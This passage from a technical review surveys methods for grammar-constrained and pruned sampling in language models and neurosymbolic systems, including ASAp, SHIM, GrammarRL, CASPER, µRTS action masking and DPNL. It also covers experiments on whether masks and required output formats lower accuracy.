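*Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, by Park, Wang and colleagues, introduces ASAp, another method for estimating completion mass. It starts by assuming that every allowed choice leads to a valid answer. Whenever the mask removes probability during a sample, ASAp lowers its estimates for the prefixes that led there and uses the new estimates for the next sample.

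In the five-bit example, the first sample still starts with 0 half the time. If it does, the mask removes half the probability at each of the next four steps. The program can then calculate that the completion mass after a 0 is 1/16, and all later samples start with 0 with the correct probability of 1/17. A real language model has far too many prefixes for the method to work this quickly, because the program gets little information about prefixes it hasn't visited.

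Özgü and colleagues compared ASAp with plain masking on their 14 small grammars. ASAp took 16.62 seconds per sample, compared with 2.97 for masking. After 100 samples per grammar, ASAp was still further from the target distribution than masking on 11 of the 14, which shows how slowly it learns. ASAp should approach the target eventually, but they stopped at 100 samples because running it to convergence would have taken too long, so the test didn't measure how accurate it can become.

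ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full SQL grammar. Two related methods were also slow in a smaller test. One, which revises finished samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo, took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid sample as Özgü and colleagues' corrector.

### A small corrector trained in advance

That corrector, SHIM, learns before generation starts. It samples 1,000 texts from the language model without constraints and checks which ones are valid. For every token in these texts, it records the parser state, the lexer state, the token and whether the finished text was valid. A small model then learns to predict validity from the two states and the token. For example, if 150 of 200 texts containing a certain combination of these features were valid, the small model's estimate of the completion mass there should be close to 0.75.

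The lexer state helps when a token ends in the middle of a word. In this benchmark, if the model has written `(bv`, the parser has registered only the opening bracket, but the lexer has already narrowed the operator to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`.

During generation, the program multiplies the probability of each allowed token by SHIM's estimate and rescales. It never restores a token that the mask has removed, so the output is still guaranteed to be valid. The correction is approximate because the language model can continue two texts very differently even when they have the same parser state, lexer state and next token.

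Özgü and colleagues tested several versions. The table gives the average time per sample and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target over the 14 grammars, where lower is better:

| Method | Time per sample | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | 2.97 s | 0.165 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 16.62 s | 0.351 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 3.64 s | 0.035 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 2.52 s | 0.038 |
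| SHIM, logistic regression on next token only | 2.45 s | 0.129 |

The logistic version reduced the divergence on 12 of the 14 grammars and was faster than plain masking. Özgü and colleagues suspect that it is faster because it avoids choices that force long endings, so its texts need fewer steps. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that pruning produced overlong bracket strings.

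Preparation takes little time compared with ASAp. Generating 1,000 unconstrained samples sequentially, at 3.4 seconds each, takes just under an hour, and running them in parallel is faster. Training the corrector takes at most five more minutes. Each new grammar or language model requires repeating the sampling and training.

The evidence comes from only one language model, with seven billion parameters, and the comparison with ASAp depends on the 100-sample limit. As before, the divergence covers only valid texts that appeared among 1,000 free samples. If the model almost never satisfies a constraint by itself, SHIM's training texts may include no valid ones for it to learn from.

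The logistic version was closer to the target than plain masking on three of four SQL queries from Spider, and further away on the fourth, the only one that joined several tables. It took 4.78 seconds per sample there, compared with 3.86 for masking and about 80 for ASAp, so it lost its speed advantage over masking. Even so, SHIM is the most practical of these corrections when many requests share a grammar, provided the model produces enough valid text to train SHIM.

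### Training with the pruner in place

All the methods so far for language models leave the model unchanged. If the pruner is part of the network during training, the network can learn to compensate for it.

This follows from the equations of A-NeSI. Van Krieken and colleagues draw random beliefs about the digits, sample a pair of digits from them and compute the sum. The network then predicts the sum and the two digits step by step, and training minimises

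$$\left(\log \frac{q(w, y)}{p(w)}\right)^2$$

Here $w$ is the pair of digits, $y$ is their sum, $p(w)$ is the pair's probability under the beliefs, and $q(w, y)$ is the network's probability after pruning and rescaling. The loss is zero for every pair only if the two probabilities always agree. When they do, the digits chosen for a given sum follow the target distribution.

In the earlier example, the digits sum to 13, and the first image should be read as a 5 with probability 0.968 and as a 9 with probability 0.032. Without a pruner, the network has to learn these probabilities and also learn to assign zero probability to 3. With the pruner, it needs to learn only the proportions between allowed choices. It could assign 0.484 to 5, 0.016 to 9 and 0.5 to 3, because removing the 3 leaves 5 and 9 in the right ratio. A mask added after training leaves the proportions between allowed choices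 unchanged at each step, so it cannot correct them if they are wrong.

For tightly constrained problems, van Krieken and colleagues propose that the pruned network also supply its own training examples. This introduces some bias, which shrinks as the network improves.

Once trained, the network needs no extra samples or weights, but it only approximates the ideal, and the approximation gets worse for large problems. With 15-digit numbers, the version with a pruner got 76.5 percent of sums right when an ordinary program added the recognised digits, but 59.9 percent when the network predicted the sum itself.

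*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) adapts a language model to its mask by reinforcement learning. For each input, the model samples three answers under the mask, and a beam search, which follows several promising prefixes at once, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each answer by its probability given the input and by the probability of the input given the answer. The second score penalises generic answers that lose information. Training raises the probability of answers that score better than the others in their group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

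Unlike A-NeSI, GrammarRL uses the mask only to generate answers, and computes both the scores and the probabilities in the loss without it. Rescaling can make a valid answer look probable even when the model gave each of its tokens a low probability, and Tuccio and colleagues want the scores to reflect those low probabilities.

The model can still learn to avoid choices that lead to bad answers under the mask. In one example, the original model would most likely write "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The most likely remaining word is "real", which leads to "real disaster" when the right answer is "major success". After training, the model's most likely word at that point is "major".

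GrammarRL does not recover the original model's distribution, because it changes the model to optimise a score. In tests on Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, it scored an average of 9.8 points higher than masking and then choosing the most probable token. The tasks were sign-language glosses, text classification and recognising names.

Tuccio and colleagues also compared the smallest model with weighted sampling methods that used ten particles. On glosses, GrammarRL scored 0.554 and importance sampling scored 0.302. On text classification, importance sampling did better, scoring 0.442 to GrammarRL's 0.400. The sampling methods also weighted answers by additional scores, so the comparison does not show how good the target distribution would have been. Once trained, GrammarRL needs only one pass per answer, but it must be retrained for each new grammar.

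### Projection instead of rescaling

CASPER also places the constraint inside the network, but it changes the probabilities by projection. Before training, it goes through the variables from last to first and derives rules that show which values of each variable still allow a valid completion. These rules act as an exact pruner. The time this takes grows exponentially with the conflict width, which is roughly the largest number of earlier variables it must check together when choosing a value.

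CASPER changes the probabilities only if the most probable value is forbidden. Konathala and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where only the first value is allowed. With a small safety margin, the projection changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2.

In this example, the forbidden values still have a combined probability of 0.595. The guarantee therefore holds only if the program takes the most probable value, and sampling from these probabilities would often break the constraint. CASPER returns one valid answer and is not designed to recover the distribution.

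Its advantage over SPL is speed. In training on sums, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds for two digits and 240 seconds for 1,024 digits, whereas SPL took 4.1 seconds for two digits and could not handle 16.

Konathala and colleagues also tested how much the network gains from training with the constraint. On 12-by-12 *Warcraft* maps, CASPER found the best route in 78.7 percent of cases when they used it throughout, and in 78.3 percent when they added it only after training. When they trained a network with CASPER and then removed it, only 60.5 percent of routes were valid, slightly fewer than the 62.5 percent for a network that had never used it. In this task, nearly all the benefit came from enforcing the constraint after training.

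## How many branches pruning removes

A pruner can save work by shrinking the tree an exhaustive search must cover and by reducing the number of samples a program must draw to get a valid one. It usually does not shorten an individual walk, because a valid answer has the same number of parts with or without a pruner. How much work a program saves therefore depends on whether it searches the whole tree or only samples from it.

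### Counting the tree for a sum of 135

Suppose two two-digit numbers sum to 135 and a program chooses their four digits from left to right. Without a pruner, it has ten options at every step, so the tree has 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 nodes below the root. The exact pruner for sums allows seven first digits and 64 complete first numbers. Each first number determines the second number, so the last two steps add no branching. The pruned tree therefore has 7 + 64 + 64 + 64 = 199 nodes below the root.

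| | No pruning | Exact pruner |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 11,110 | 199 |
| Samples per valid answer, if all digits are equally likely | 156 | 1 |
| Steps in one sample | 4 | 4 |

The 156 comes from the leaves, of which only 64 in 10,000 are valid. At four steps per attempt, a program without a pruner needs 625 network calls on average to get one valid answer, and a program with one needs four. It could even skip the network whenever the mask leaves a single option, which would save two more calls here. (For texts of variable length, pruning can also change the number of steps, as it did for the bracket strings that came out twice as long as they should.)

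A program can also use the pruner only to abandon failed attempts early. It draws each digit from the network's own distribution and starts again as soon as no valid completion exists. This keeps the relative odds of valid answers the same as in rejection sampling, but it saves far fewer steps. An attempt lasts 2.4 steps on average instead of four, so a valid answer still takes about 376 steps.

These figures assume a network that gives every digit the same probability. If it instead gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, at least 96 percent of free walks are valid, and a valid answer takes about 1.04 attempts. With two 15-digit numbers, this more accurate network would need at most 1.35 attempts, while one that gives every digit the same probability would need at least $10^{15}$. Pruning therefore saves fewer retries as the network improves during training.

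The pruned tree is still large. Once the sum is fixed, the first number determines the second, so at most $10^N$ of the $10^{2N}$ pairs of $N$-digit numbers have that sum. Pruning halves the exponent, but the number of valid answers still grows exponentially with $N$. With 15 digits, up to $10^{15}$ of the $10^{30}$ leaves remain. Visiting them all would take too long, but sampling one takes only 30 steps.

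### A-NeSI with and without its pruner

Van Krieken and colleagues write that pruning "significantly reduces the number of branches" their algorithm explores during training, but report no counts. We can calculate them for the single-digit task. A-NeSI chooses the two digits of the sum before the two image digits, so its full tree has 2 + 20 + 200 + 2,000 = 2,222 nodes. An exact pruner leaves 2 + 19 + 100 + 100 = 221 nodes.

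However, the training procedure for digit sums draws digits at random and computes their sum, so every training example is valid. The network only computes the probability of that one answer and does not explore this tree. Pruning would save retries only if the network supplied its own training examples, as van Krieken and colleagues propose for tightly constrained problems.

For each length of number, A-NeSI was trained ten times with the pruner and ten times without it, and scored on how often it got the sum right. In symbolic prediction, an ordinary program adds up the most probable digits. In neural prediction, the network predicts the sum directly.

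| Digits per number | Symbolic, no pruner | Symbolic, with pruner | Neural, no pruner | Neural, with pruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.37% | 97.57% | 97.37% | 97.57% |
| 2 | 96.04% | 95.82% | 96.05% | 95.82% |
| 4 | 92.11% | 92.40% | 92.14% | 92.38% |
| 15 | 76.84% | 76.46% | 61.77% | 59.88% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. The largest, 1.89 points, favours the version without a pruner, and the standard deviation between runs in that case was two to three points. The results support the claim that adding the guarantee reduces accuracy little, if at all, but they do not show that pruning makes training more effective.

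This test had little chance of showing a benefit. When the network predicts the sum, it chooses among $2 \cdot 10^N$ combinations of digits, and only the highest (199 for two-digit numbers) is impossible. Nearly all the pruning happens afterwards, when the network picks image digits to explain the sum, and the table does not include scores for those explanations. In symbolic prediction, the pruner can affect the answer only through training.

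In *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025) reran both versions with a single pass through the training data. The pruned version was less accurate at every length from one to four digits, though the gap was negligible for one and three. For four digits, it got 59.1 percent of sums right, compared with 65.8 percent without the pruner. It was slightly faster, taking 24.5 milliseconds of reasoning per example instead of 26.8.

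### Masking invalid actions in a strategy game

Pruning makes a much clearer difference when a system has to find its training examples by trial and error. Huang and Ontañón tested this in 2020 with µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent starts with a base and a worker. It earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back, and a game lasts at most 200 steps.

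Each action has eight components, including the acting unit's map square, what the unit does, and which square it attacks. Huang and Ontañón count about 2.4 million possible actions on a 4-by-4 map and 3.1 billion on a 24-by-24 map. The network scores the options for each component separately, so it needs only 1,188 scores on the 24-by-24 map.

Usually only two squares contain a unit that the agent can command. A square chosen at random is one of them one time in eight on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. The mask excluded the other squares and restricted the attack targets in a similar way. It did not check the remaining components, so the agent could still make invalid choices, such as harvesting in the wrong direction.

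Huang and Ontañón compared this mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. They trained four agents per setting for 500,000 steps each. The table shows the average score at the end of training, using the best of the four penalties for each map:

| Map | Score with mask | Training needed to reach 40 points with mask | Score with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 8.7% | 40.0 |
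| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 11.1% | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 11.5% | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 18.4% | 0.5 |

The largest map had 36 times as many squares as the smallest, but training with the mask took only about twice as long. Masked agents earned their first point within about 400 steps on every map. On the three larger maps, penalised agents took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps to earn theirs and then failed to improve. Most of them learned to stop selecting invalid squares but collected almost nothing. A penalty of one point was large enough that agents scored zero even on the smallest map.

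Huang and Ontañón also prove that masking is compatible with the usual learning rule, the policy gradient, which adjusts a network's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The theorem behind this rule requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the parameters. In any state, the mask leaves the scores of valid actions unchanged and replaces the scores of invalid ones with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax that follows, so the theorem applies to the masked policy. The gradient computed from the masked probabilities is thus a valid policy gradient for that policy.

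Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with equal scores, picks the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient for the four scores is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask forbids the third action, the gradient becomes 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The zero means that this step provides no training signal for the forbidden action's score, not even to lower it.

An agent trained with a mask still depends on it after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, the average score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. Agents selected an invalid square about 150 times per game on the largest map. On the three larger maps, they still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

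Taking the mask into account in the gradient also matters. In another version, the agent chose its actions with the mask, but the program computed the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. These agents reached similar or better scores, but on the largest map they needed 49.1 percent of the training time instead of 18.4 percent, and their behaviour changed much more abruptly between updates.

Later work masks actions that are valid but redundant. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze in which the agent switches actuators around its body on or off and moves in the sum of their directions. Twelve actuators give 4,096 possible actions but at most 729 different movements, because opposite actuators cancel out. The method trains a network to estimate how strongly each action affects the next state, groups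 actions with similar effects, and masks those with relatively little effect in each group. Such a mask can remove far more branches than a mask based only on the game's rules, but because it relies on learned estimates, it can also remove an action that the agent needs.

### Pruning an exact calculation

The size of the tree matters most when a program has to account for every branch. DPNL, an algorithm by Valentin and colleagues, computes the exact probability that the digits in a set of images have a given sum. It fixes one digit at a time, and after each one a procedure called an oracle checks whether the outcome is already certain. If no choice of the remaining digits gives that sum, the branch counts as 0, and if every choice does, it counts as 1. Otherwise, DPNL tries all ten values of another digit and adds up the results, weighted by their probabilities.

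Stopping at 0 is ordinary pruning, and it does not change the total because impossible branches contribute nothing. Stopping at 1 also saves work here, but a sampler would still have to choose the remaining parts of the answer.

The oracle for sums works through the columns from right to left. Once it knows both digits in a column, it compares the result with the corresponding digit of the sum. For 135, this rules out 90 of the 100 pairs of final digits. One can work out the number of oracle calls from the published algorithm and compare it with the measured time per training example:

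| Digits per number | Calls without pruning | Calls with DPNL's oracle | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 1.1 ms |
| 2 | 11,111 | 1,211 | 9.9 ms |
| 3 | 1,111,111 | 12,211 | 107.9 ms |
| 4 | 111,111,111 | 122,211 | 1,248.5 ms |

The running time is roughly proportional to the number of calls, at eight to ten microseconds each. For single digits, the oracle doesn't reduce the number of calls, because it can rule out a branch only once both digits in a column are known. For four digits, it reduces the number of calls by a factor of about 900. Without pruning, the search would take about 18 minutes per example at the same time per call.

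DeepProbLog took 23.8 milliseconds for one digit and 478.4 for two. With three digits, it exceeded the six-hour limit for a training run. DPNL and DeepProbLog were about equally accurate where both finished, as expected, because both compute exact probabilities.

Each extra digit still makes DPNL about ten times slower. At 15 digits, a single example would take nearly 4,000 years. A program that merges all branches with the same carry needs only about 3,000 steps. For sums, merging equivalent branches helps far more than removing impossible ones.

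Valentin and colleagues also tested a version that stops early. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 for the probability it is computing. When the oracle confirms a branch, the program adds the branch's probability to the lower bound; if the oracle rejects the branch, the program subtracts that probability from the upper bound, so each pruned branch narrows the range. With a limit of 0.05 seconds per example, this version reached 83.5 percent accuracy on four-digit sums, compared with 82.6 percent for the exact calculation.

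### Pruning the possible labels

When the training data give only the sum of the digits shown in the images, a network has to learn from every digit combination that could have produced it. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) presents Clipper, which discards some of these combinations during training. Clipper treats images with very similar internal representations as showing the same digit.

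For example, two digits that sum to 8 have nine possible combinations. Suppose the first image closely resembles one from a pair that sums to 2. The first image can then show only 0, 1 or 2, which leaves three combinations for its pair. If it also resembles an image from a pair that sums to 16, it would also have to show 7, 8 or 9, and no combination would remain. Clipper therefore runs an optimisation program to select which similarities to use. The program removes as many combinations as it can while keeping at least one for every training example.

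In tests with sums of three digits, Clipper removed about a fifth of the combinations and kept 89 to 96 percent of the correct ones. It is not an exact pruner, because all the combinations it removes satisfy the constraint.

The effect of pruning on accuracy depended on the amount of training data. With 100 examples, the accuracy of the neurosymbolic system Scallop rose from 43.5 to 60.1 percent, although results varied widely between the three runs. With the full dataset, Scallop's accuracy was already 99.1 percent and barely changed. In another test with 100 examples but smaller training batches, two versions of Clipper lowered Scallop's accuracy from 53.5 percent to 41.7 and 44.5 percent, while a third raised it to 68.0 percent.

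The largest gain was in matching videos to descriptions of their actions, where Scallop's accuracy rose from 26.4 to 74.9 percent in a single run. Removing a fifth of the combinations would not make a search much faster, so the benefit probably comes from giving the network less ambiguous examples. In the tests with three-digit sums, Clipper added about 6 percent to Scallop's training time and up to 19 percent to that of Dolphin, a faster system.

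### When the checks are worth their cost

Pruning saves time only if its checks cost less than the work they avoid. Suppose an answer has $n$ parts, each network call costs $C$, and the checks at each step cost $K$. Let $Z$ again be the probability that a free walk ends in a valid answer. Rejection sampling then costs $nC/Z$ per valid answer on average, and an exact pruner costs $n(C + K)$. Pruning is cheaper if

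$$\frac{K}{C} < \frac{1}{Z} - 1$$

For a sum of 135 and equally likely digits, the checks at each step could take as long as 155 network calls and still be worthwhile. If the network gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, the checks have to take less than about 4 percent of the time of a call. For the function calls that Dang and colleagues tested, the budget-aware mask added about 10 percent to the time per token, so it saves time whenever fewer than about 91 percent of unconstrained outputs are valid. Even when more outputs are valid, a system that needs a valid answer within a fixed time may still need the pruner, because rejection sampling has no maximum number of attempts.

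Valentin and colleagues point out that an oracle has to balance how much it prunes against how long it takes. An oracle that tried every completion would prune perfectly, but it would have to run the whole search, starting with 10,000 combinations at the root for a sum of 135.

Their own oracle for sums is not quite equivalent to an exact one even when the program chooses the digits in the right order, although they describe it that way. If two digits have to sum to 13 and the first is a 3, the oracle returns "unknown", although no second digit fits. For 135, an exact oracle would need 851 calls instead of 1,211, so it would save time only if each call took less than about 1.4 times as long as a call to theirs.

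Pruning can sometimes use a quick test instead of a very long list. Valentin and colleagues give the example of checking whether one point can be reached from another in a graph where each connection exists with some probability. Their oracle treats every undecided connection as present and rejects the branch if the target is still unreachable. This takes one ordinary search of the graph, whereas DeepProbLog first lists every path without loops. A fully connected graph with ten points has 109,601 such paths between any two points.

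## Whether valid-only sampling gives more correct answers

A program can sample valid answers quickly even when most of them are wrong. For example, (4, 9) was a valid but incorrect reading of images of a 5 and an 8. Without a pruner, a sample can be correct, valid but wrong, or invalid. An exact pruner removes the invalid samples, and its effect on accuracy depends on how much of their probability goes to correct answers and how much goes to valid but wrong ones.

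Researchers disagree about whether pruning makes a language model less accurate. In June 2026, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues reported in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* that models wrote fewer working programs with a pruner than without one. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued that pruning does not reduce accuracy as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same.

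### Why a correct answer does not become less likely

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues compares a pruned and an unpruned model under four premises:

- Both models have the same prompt and have already written the same reasoning, so only the final answer can differ.
- Exactly one string of tokens counts as the correct answer.
- The constraint permits this string.
- At every step, the mask leaves at least one token with positive probability.

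Accuracy is then the probability of the correct string. Pruning cannot lower it, because rescaling divides the probability of a valid string by numbers no greater than 1. Accuracy rises if the mask removes invalid branches with nonzero probability along the path to the correct string, and otherwise it stays the same. A mask that only enforces braces and quotation marks therefore doesn't raise the accuracy of a model that already writes them correctly.

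The premise of a single correct string can be relaxed. If several strings are correct and the constraint permits all of them, none becomes less likely, so their total probability cannot fall. It can fall if the constraint forbids some of them. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, four models had to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that permitted only these two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Another mask forbade both words and permitted ten related ones, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". It lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though every review still had a suitable label.

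### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not rule out that all the freed probability goes to wrong answers. In the earlier five-bit example, all of it goes to 00000. If the correct string is 10110, the share of correct answers stays at 3 percent, while the share of valid but wrong answers rises from 50 to 97 percent. A format check would have caught nearly half of the wrong answers before pruning, but it catches none afterward.

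The proof also concerns sampling, whereas most of the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues always took the most probable token. Pruning still cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one when tokens are chosen this way. If the unpruned program writes the correct string, each token in it was the most probable at its step, and it remains so after the mask removes others. But raising the correct answer's probability no longer guarantees higher accuracy. Suppose a model gives an invalid token a probability of 0.5, a valid but wrong one 0.3 and the correct one 0.2. Pruning doubles the correct token's probability to 0.4, but a program that takes the most probable token only switches from an invalid answer to a wrong one.

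Constraints on the reasoning itself are harder to assess. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases. Accuracy falls to zero if a constraint excludes all good reasoning and becomes perfect if it permits only good reasoning. If the constraint removes some good and some bad reasoning, accuracy can rise or fall.

If the reasoning and the answer are treated as a single string, exact pruning makes every valid and correct string at least as likely as before. It therefore cannot lower expected accuracy on a test that counts only valid outputs as correct, even when it restricts the reasoning. If the test also accepts readable answers in the wrong format, pruning removes outputs that would have counted, and accuracy can fall. Much of the dispute about reasoning depends on how the test scores outputs in the wrong format.

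### Gains on eleven open models

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and SmolLM families. In some tests, an eleventh model with 32 billion parameters extracted the answers from the other models' texts. The tasks were school-level word problems from GSM8K, competition problems from AIME 2026, and a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. They also made a harder version with eight names.

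The comparisons covered three kinds of constraint. A format constraint requires JSON but accepts any text as the answer. A validity constraint also limits the answer to a form known from the task, such as exactly four letters or a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint forces the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". In each comparison, the prompt and the required format were the same with and without the mask.

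The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the four-name puzzle when the model reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the JSON answer at the end:

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
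| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

The format constraint alone made no difference for four of the ten models and added more than 1.2 points for only one. Nearly all the gain came from the validity constraint, which added up to 17.4 points, mostly by correcting copying errors. In one example, the model worked out the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya". When exactly four letters were required, it wrote "oyaa". In another, the model without the constraint wrote "h e n e" with spaces, which a simple clean-up step could also have fixed. Neither correction involved better reasoning, so gains this large are likely only where models often miswrite an answer they have already found.

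A mask could not help models that had not found the answer. When two of the smallest models had to solve the eight-name puzzle entirely inside JSON, the format constraint made 96.2 and 99.8 percent of their outputs valid, but none of the outputs were correct.

Some of the largest gains reflect strict scoring. When Gemma2-9B had to put both its reasoning and its answer in JSON, it scored 0 percent on GSM8K without a mask and 86.7 percent with one. But it scored 82.9 percent without a mask when it could reason in ordinary text first, so it could solve most of the problems. Nguyen and colleagues counted an output as wrong if, for instance, the model wrapped correct JSON in code-block markers. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh, but argue that a scorer who accepts such outputs should also use a mask that permits them. Otherwise the mask would exclude correct answers and the proof would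 not apply.

Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. On GSM8K, the opening phrase changed accuracy by −0.3 to +2.5 points. On AIME 2026, three models gained 1.1 to 2.4 points, while Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2 to 55.6 percent. The standard deviations on AIME were about two to six points, so the small gains may be noise.

### Do required formats harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that structured output harms reasoning. They compared free text with JSON and other formats on models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Accuracy on reasoning tasks was usually lower with structured formats, and often lowest in the providers' JSON modes, which enforce valid JSON.

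But their results do not isolate the effect of a mask. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning came too late to help. In a test with GPT-4o mini on GSM8K, free text scored 94.6 percent, and asking for JSON without enforcing it scored 87.2 percent. When OpenAI's system enforced a detailed JSON schema, the score was 91.7 percent. On the last-letter puzzle, the enforced schema scored higher than free text, 86.1 percent to 83.1 percent. JSON mode also matched or improved accuracy on several classification tasks, perhaps because it limited the models to the permitted labels.

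Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Adding a mask under the same prompt lowered them by another 1.6 points. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without a mask.

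This supports Nguyen and colleagues' view that prompts explain most of the loss, but some effects of the mask were larger than the average. When the models answered mathematics problems in JSON, the mask lowered SmolLM3-3B's score by a further 11 points and the scores of two Qwen models by about 6 points each, but it made almost no difference to two other models. Lee and colleagues accepted answers in the wrong format whenever they could extract them, so these losses don't contradict the proof.

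Lee and colleagues tested four commercial models, and three of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly when a mask enforced a format other than JSON. With XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculation. An older model from the same family scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt and mask, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON.

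Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion, that the mask causes most of the loss. They gave six models 500 mathematics problems and asked for a JSON object with a list of reasoning steps and an answer to each. Describing the format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by another 9 to 28 points.

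That comparison accepts any correct answer from the unmasked model, whatever its format. Reddy and colleagues also report a prompt-only version in which an answer had to be both correct and valid JSON. Assuming that both versions used much the same prompt, their results fit together as follows:

| Model size | No mask, any format accepted | No mask, valid JSON required | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
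| 1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

If the output must be valid JSON, the mask barely reduces accuracy and sometimes improves it, which is consistent with the proof. If any readable answer will do, the mask reduces accuracy substantially, probably because the unmasked models often ignored the format and worked through the problem in their own way. The token counts in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. On the four-name puzzle in JSON, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 192 tokens without a mask and 73 with one.

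A few of the strict results do not fit the proof. On GSM8K, the 14B model scored 91.1 percent with prompting alone and 86.4 percent with a mask. The proof rules out an expected drop in accuracy if the prompt is the same and the mask permits every output the scorer accepts, so at least one of these conditions probably failed. In a test where the model had to write formulas, the prompt and the grammar required different kinds of brackets around the answer.

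Both groups recommend letting the model reason freely before enforcing the format. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft and then convert it to JSON under a mask. On the mathematics problems, this raised the 7B model's score from 43.6 to 52.8 percent and the 14B model's from 47.6 to 58.6 percent. Among the four models with reported figures, the conversion preserved only 73 to 84 percent of correct drafts and almost never repaired a wrong one. Lee and colleagues found that a similar two-step method significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two. For tasks that need several steps of reasoning, masking only the final answer is therefore the safer default.

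### When a pruner forbids working programs

A pruner for program code often excludes correct answers, while a format constraint rarely does because it can leave the answer open to any text. Biagiola and colleagues explain this with three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those that are valid in the target language, and those the pruner permits. Pruning helps if it mainly removes invalid programs the model might have written, but does harm if it removes valid programs the model was likely to write.

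They define the alignment of the three sets as the number of programs in all three divided by the number in at least one. A programming language permits infinitely many programs, so this ratio is more useful for thinking about alignment than for calculating it. In one experiment, they use a simpler measure, the share of a model's programs that pass the pruner's checks.

Biagiola and colleagues retested a pruner for TypeScript, a programming language that checks whether each value has the right type. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), which introduced the pruner, reported that it more than halved compilation errors and consistently increased the share of working programs. The retest used the same six models, which have 2 to 34 billion parameters, at three levels of randomness. Each setting was run ten times on 159 programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark.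 Two of the models also attempted 390 tasks from another benchmark, MBPP.

This time, the models wrote significantly more working programs without the pruner in 22 of 24 comparisons. The table shows some of the results at the lowest level of randomness:

| Model and benchmark | Pass tests, no pruner | Pass tests, with pruner | Compile, no pruner | Compile, with pruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
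| CodeLlama-34B, HumanEval | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% | 96.4% | 87.5% |

The pruner is so strict that it rejects some valid programs. In TypeScript, a function may call another function that the program defines only later. The pruner forbids such a call because it cannot check, when the model writes it, whether the definition will follow. It also does not support imports or user-defined types. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the pruner, the pruner would have rejected 982, or 23 percent.

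In one task, the model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined afterwards. The pruner allowed `is` but not the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then defined a helper function that it never used. The result compiled but did not solve the task. In other cases, a forced choice like this led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

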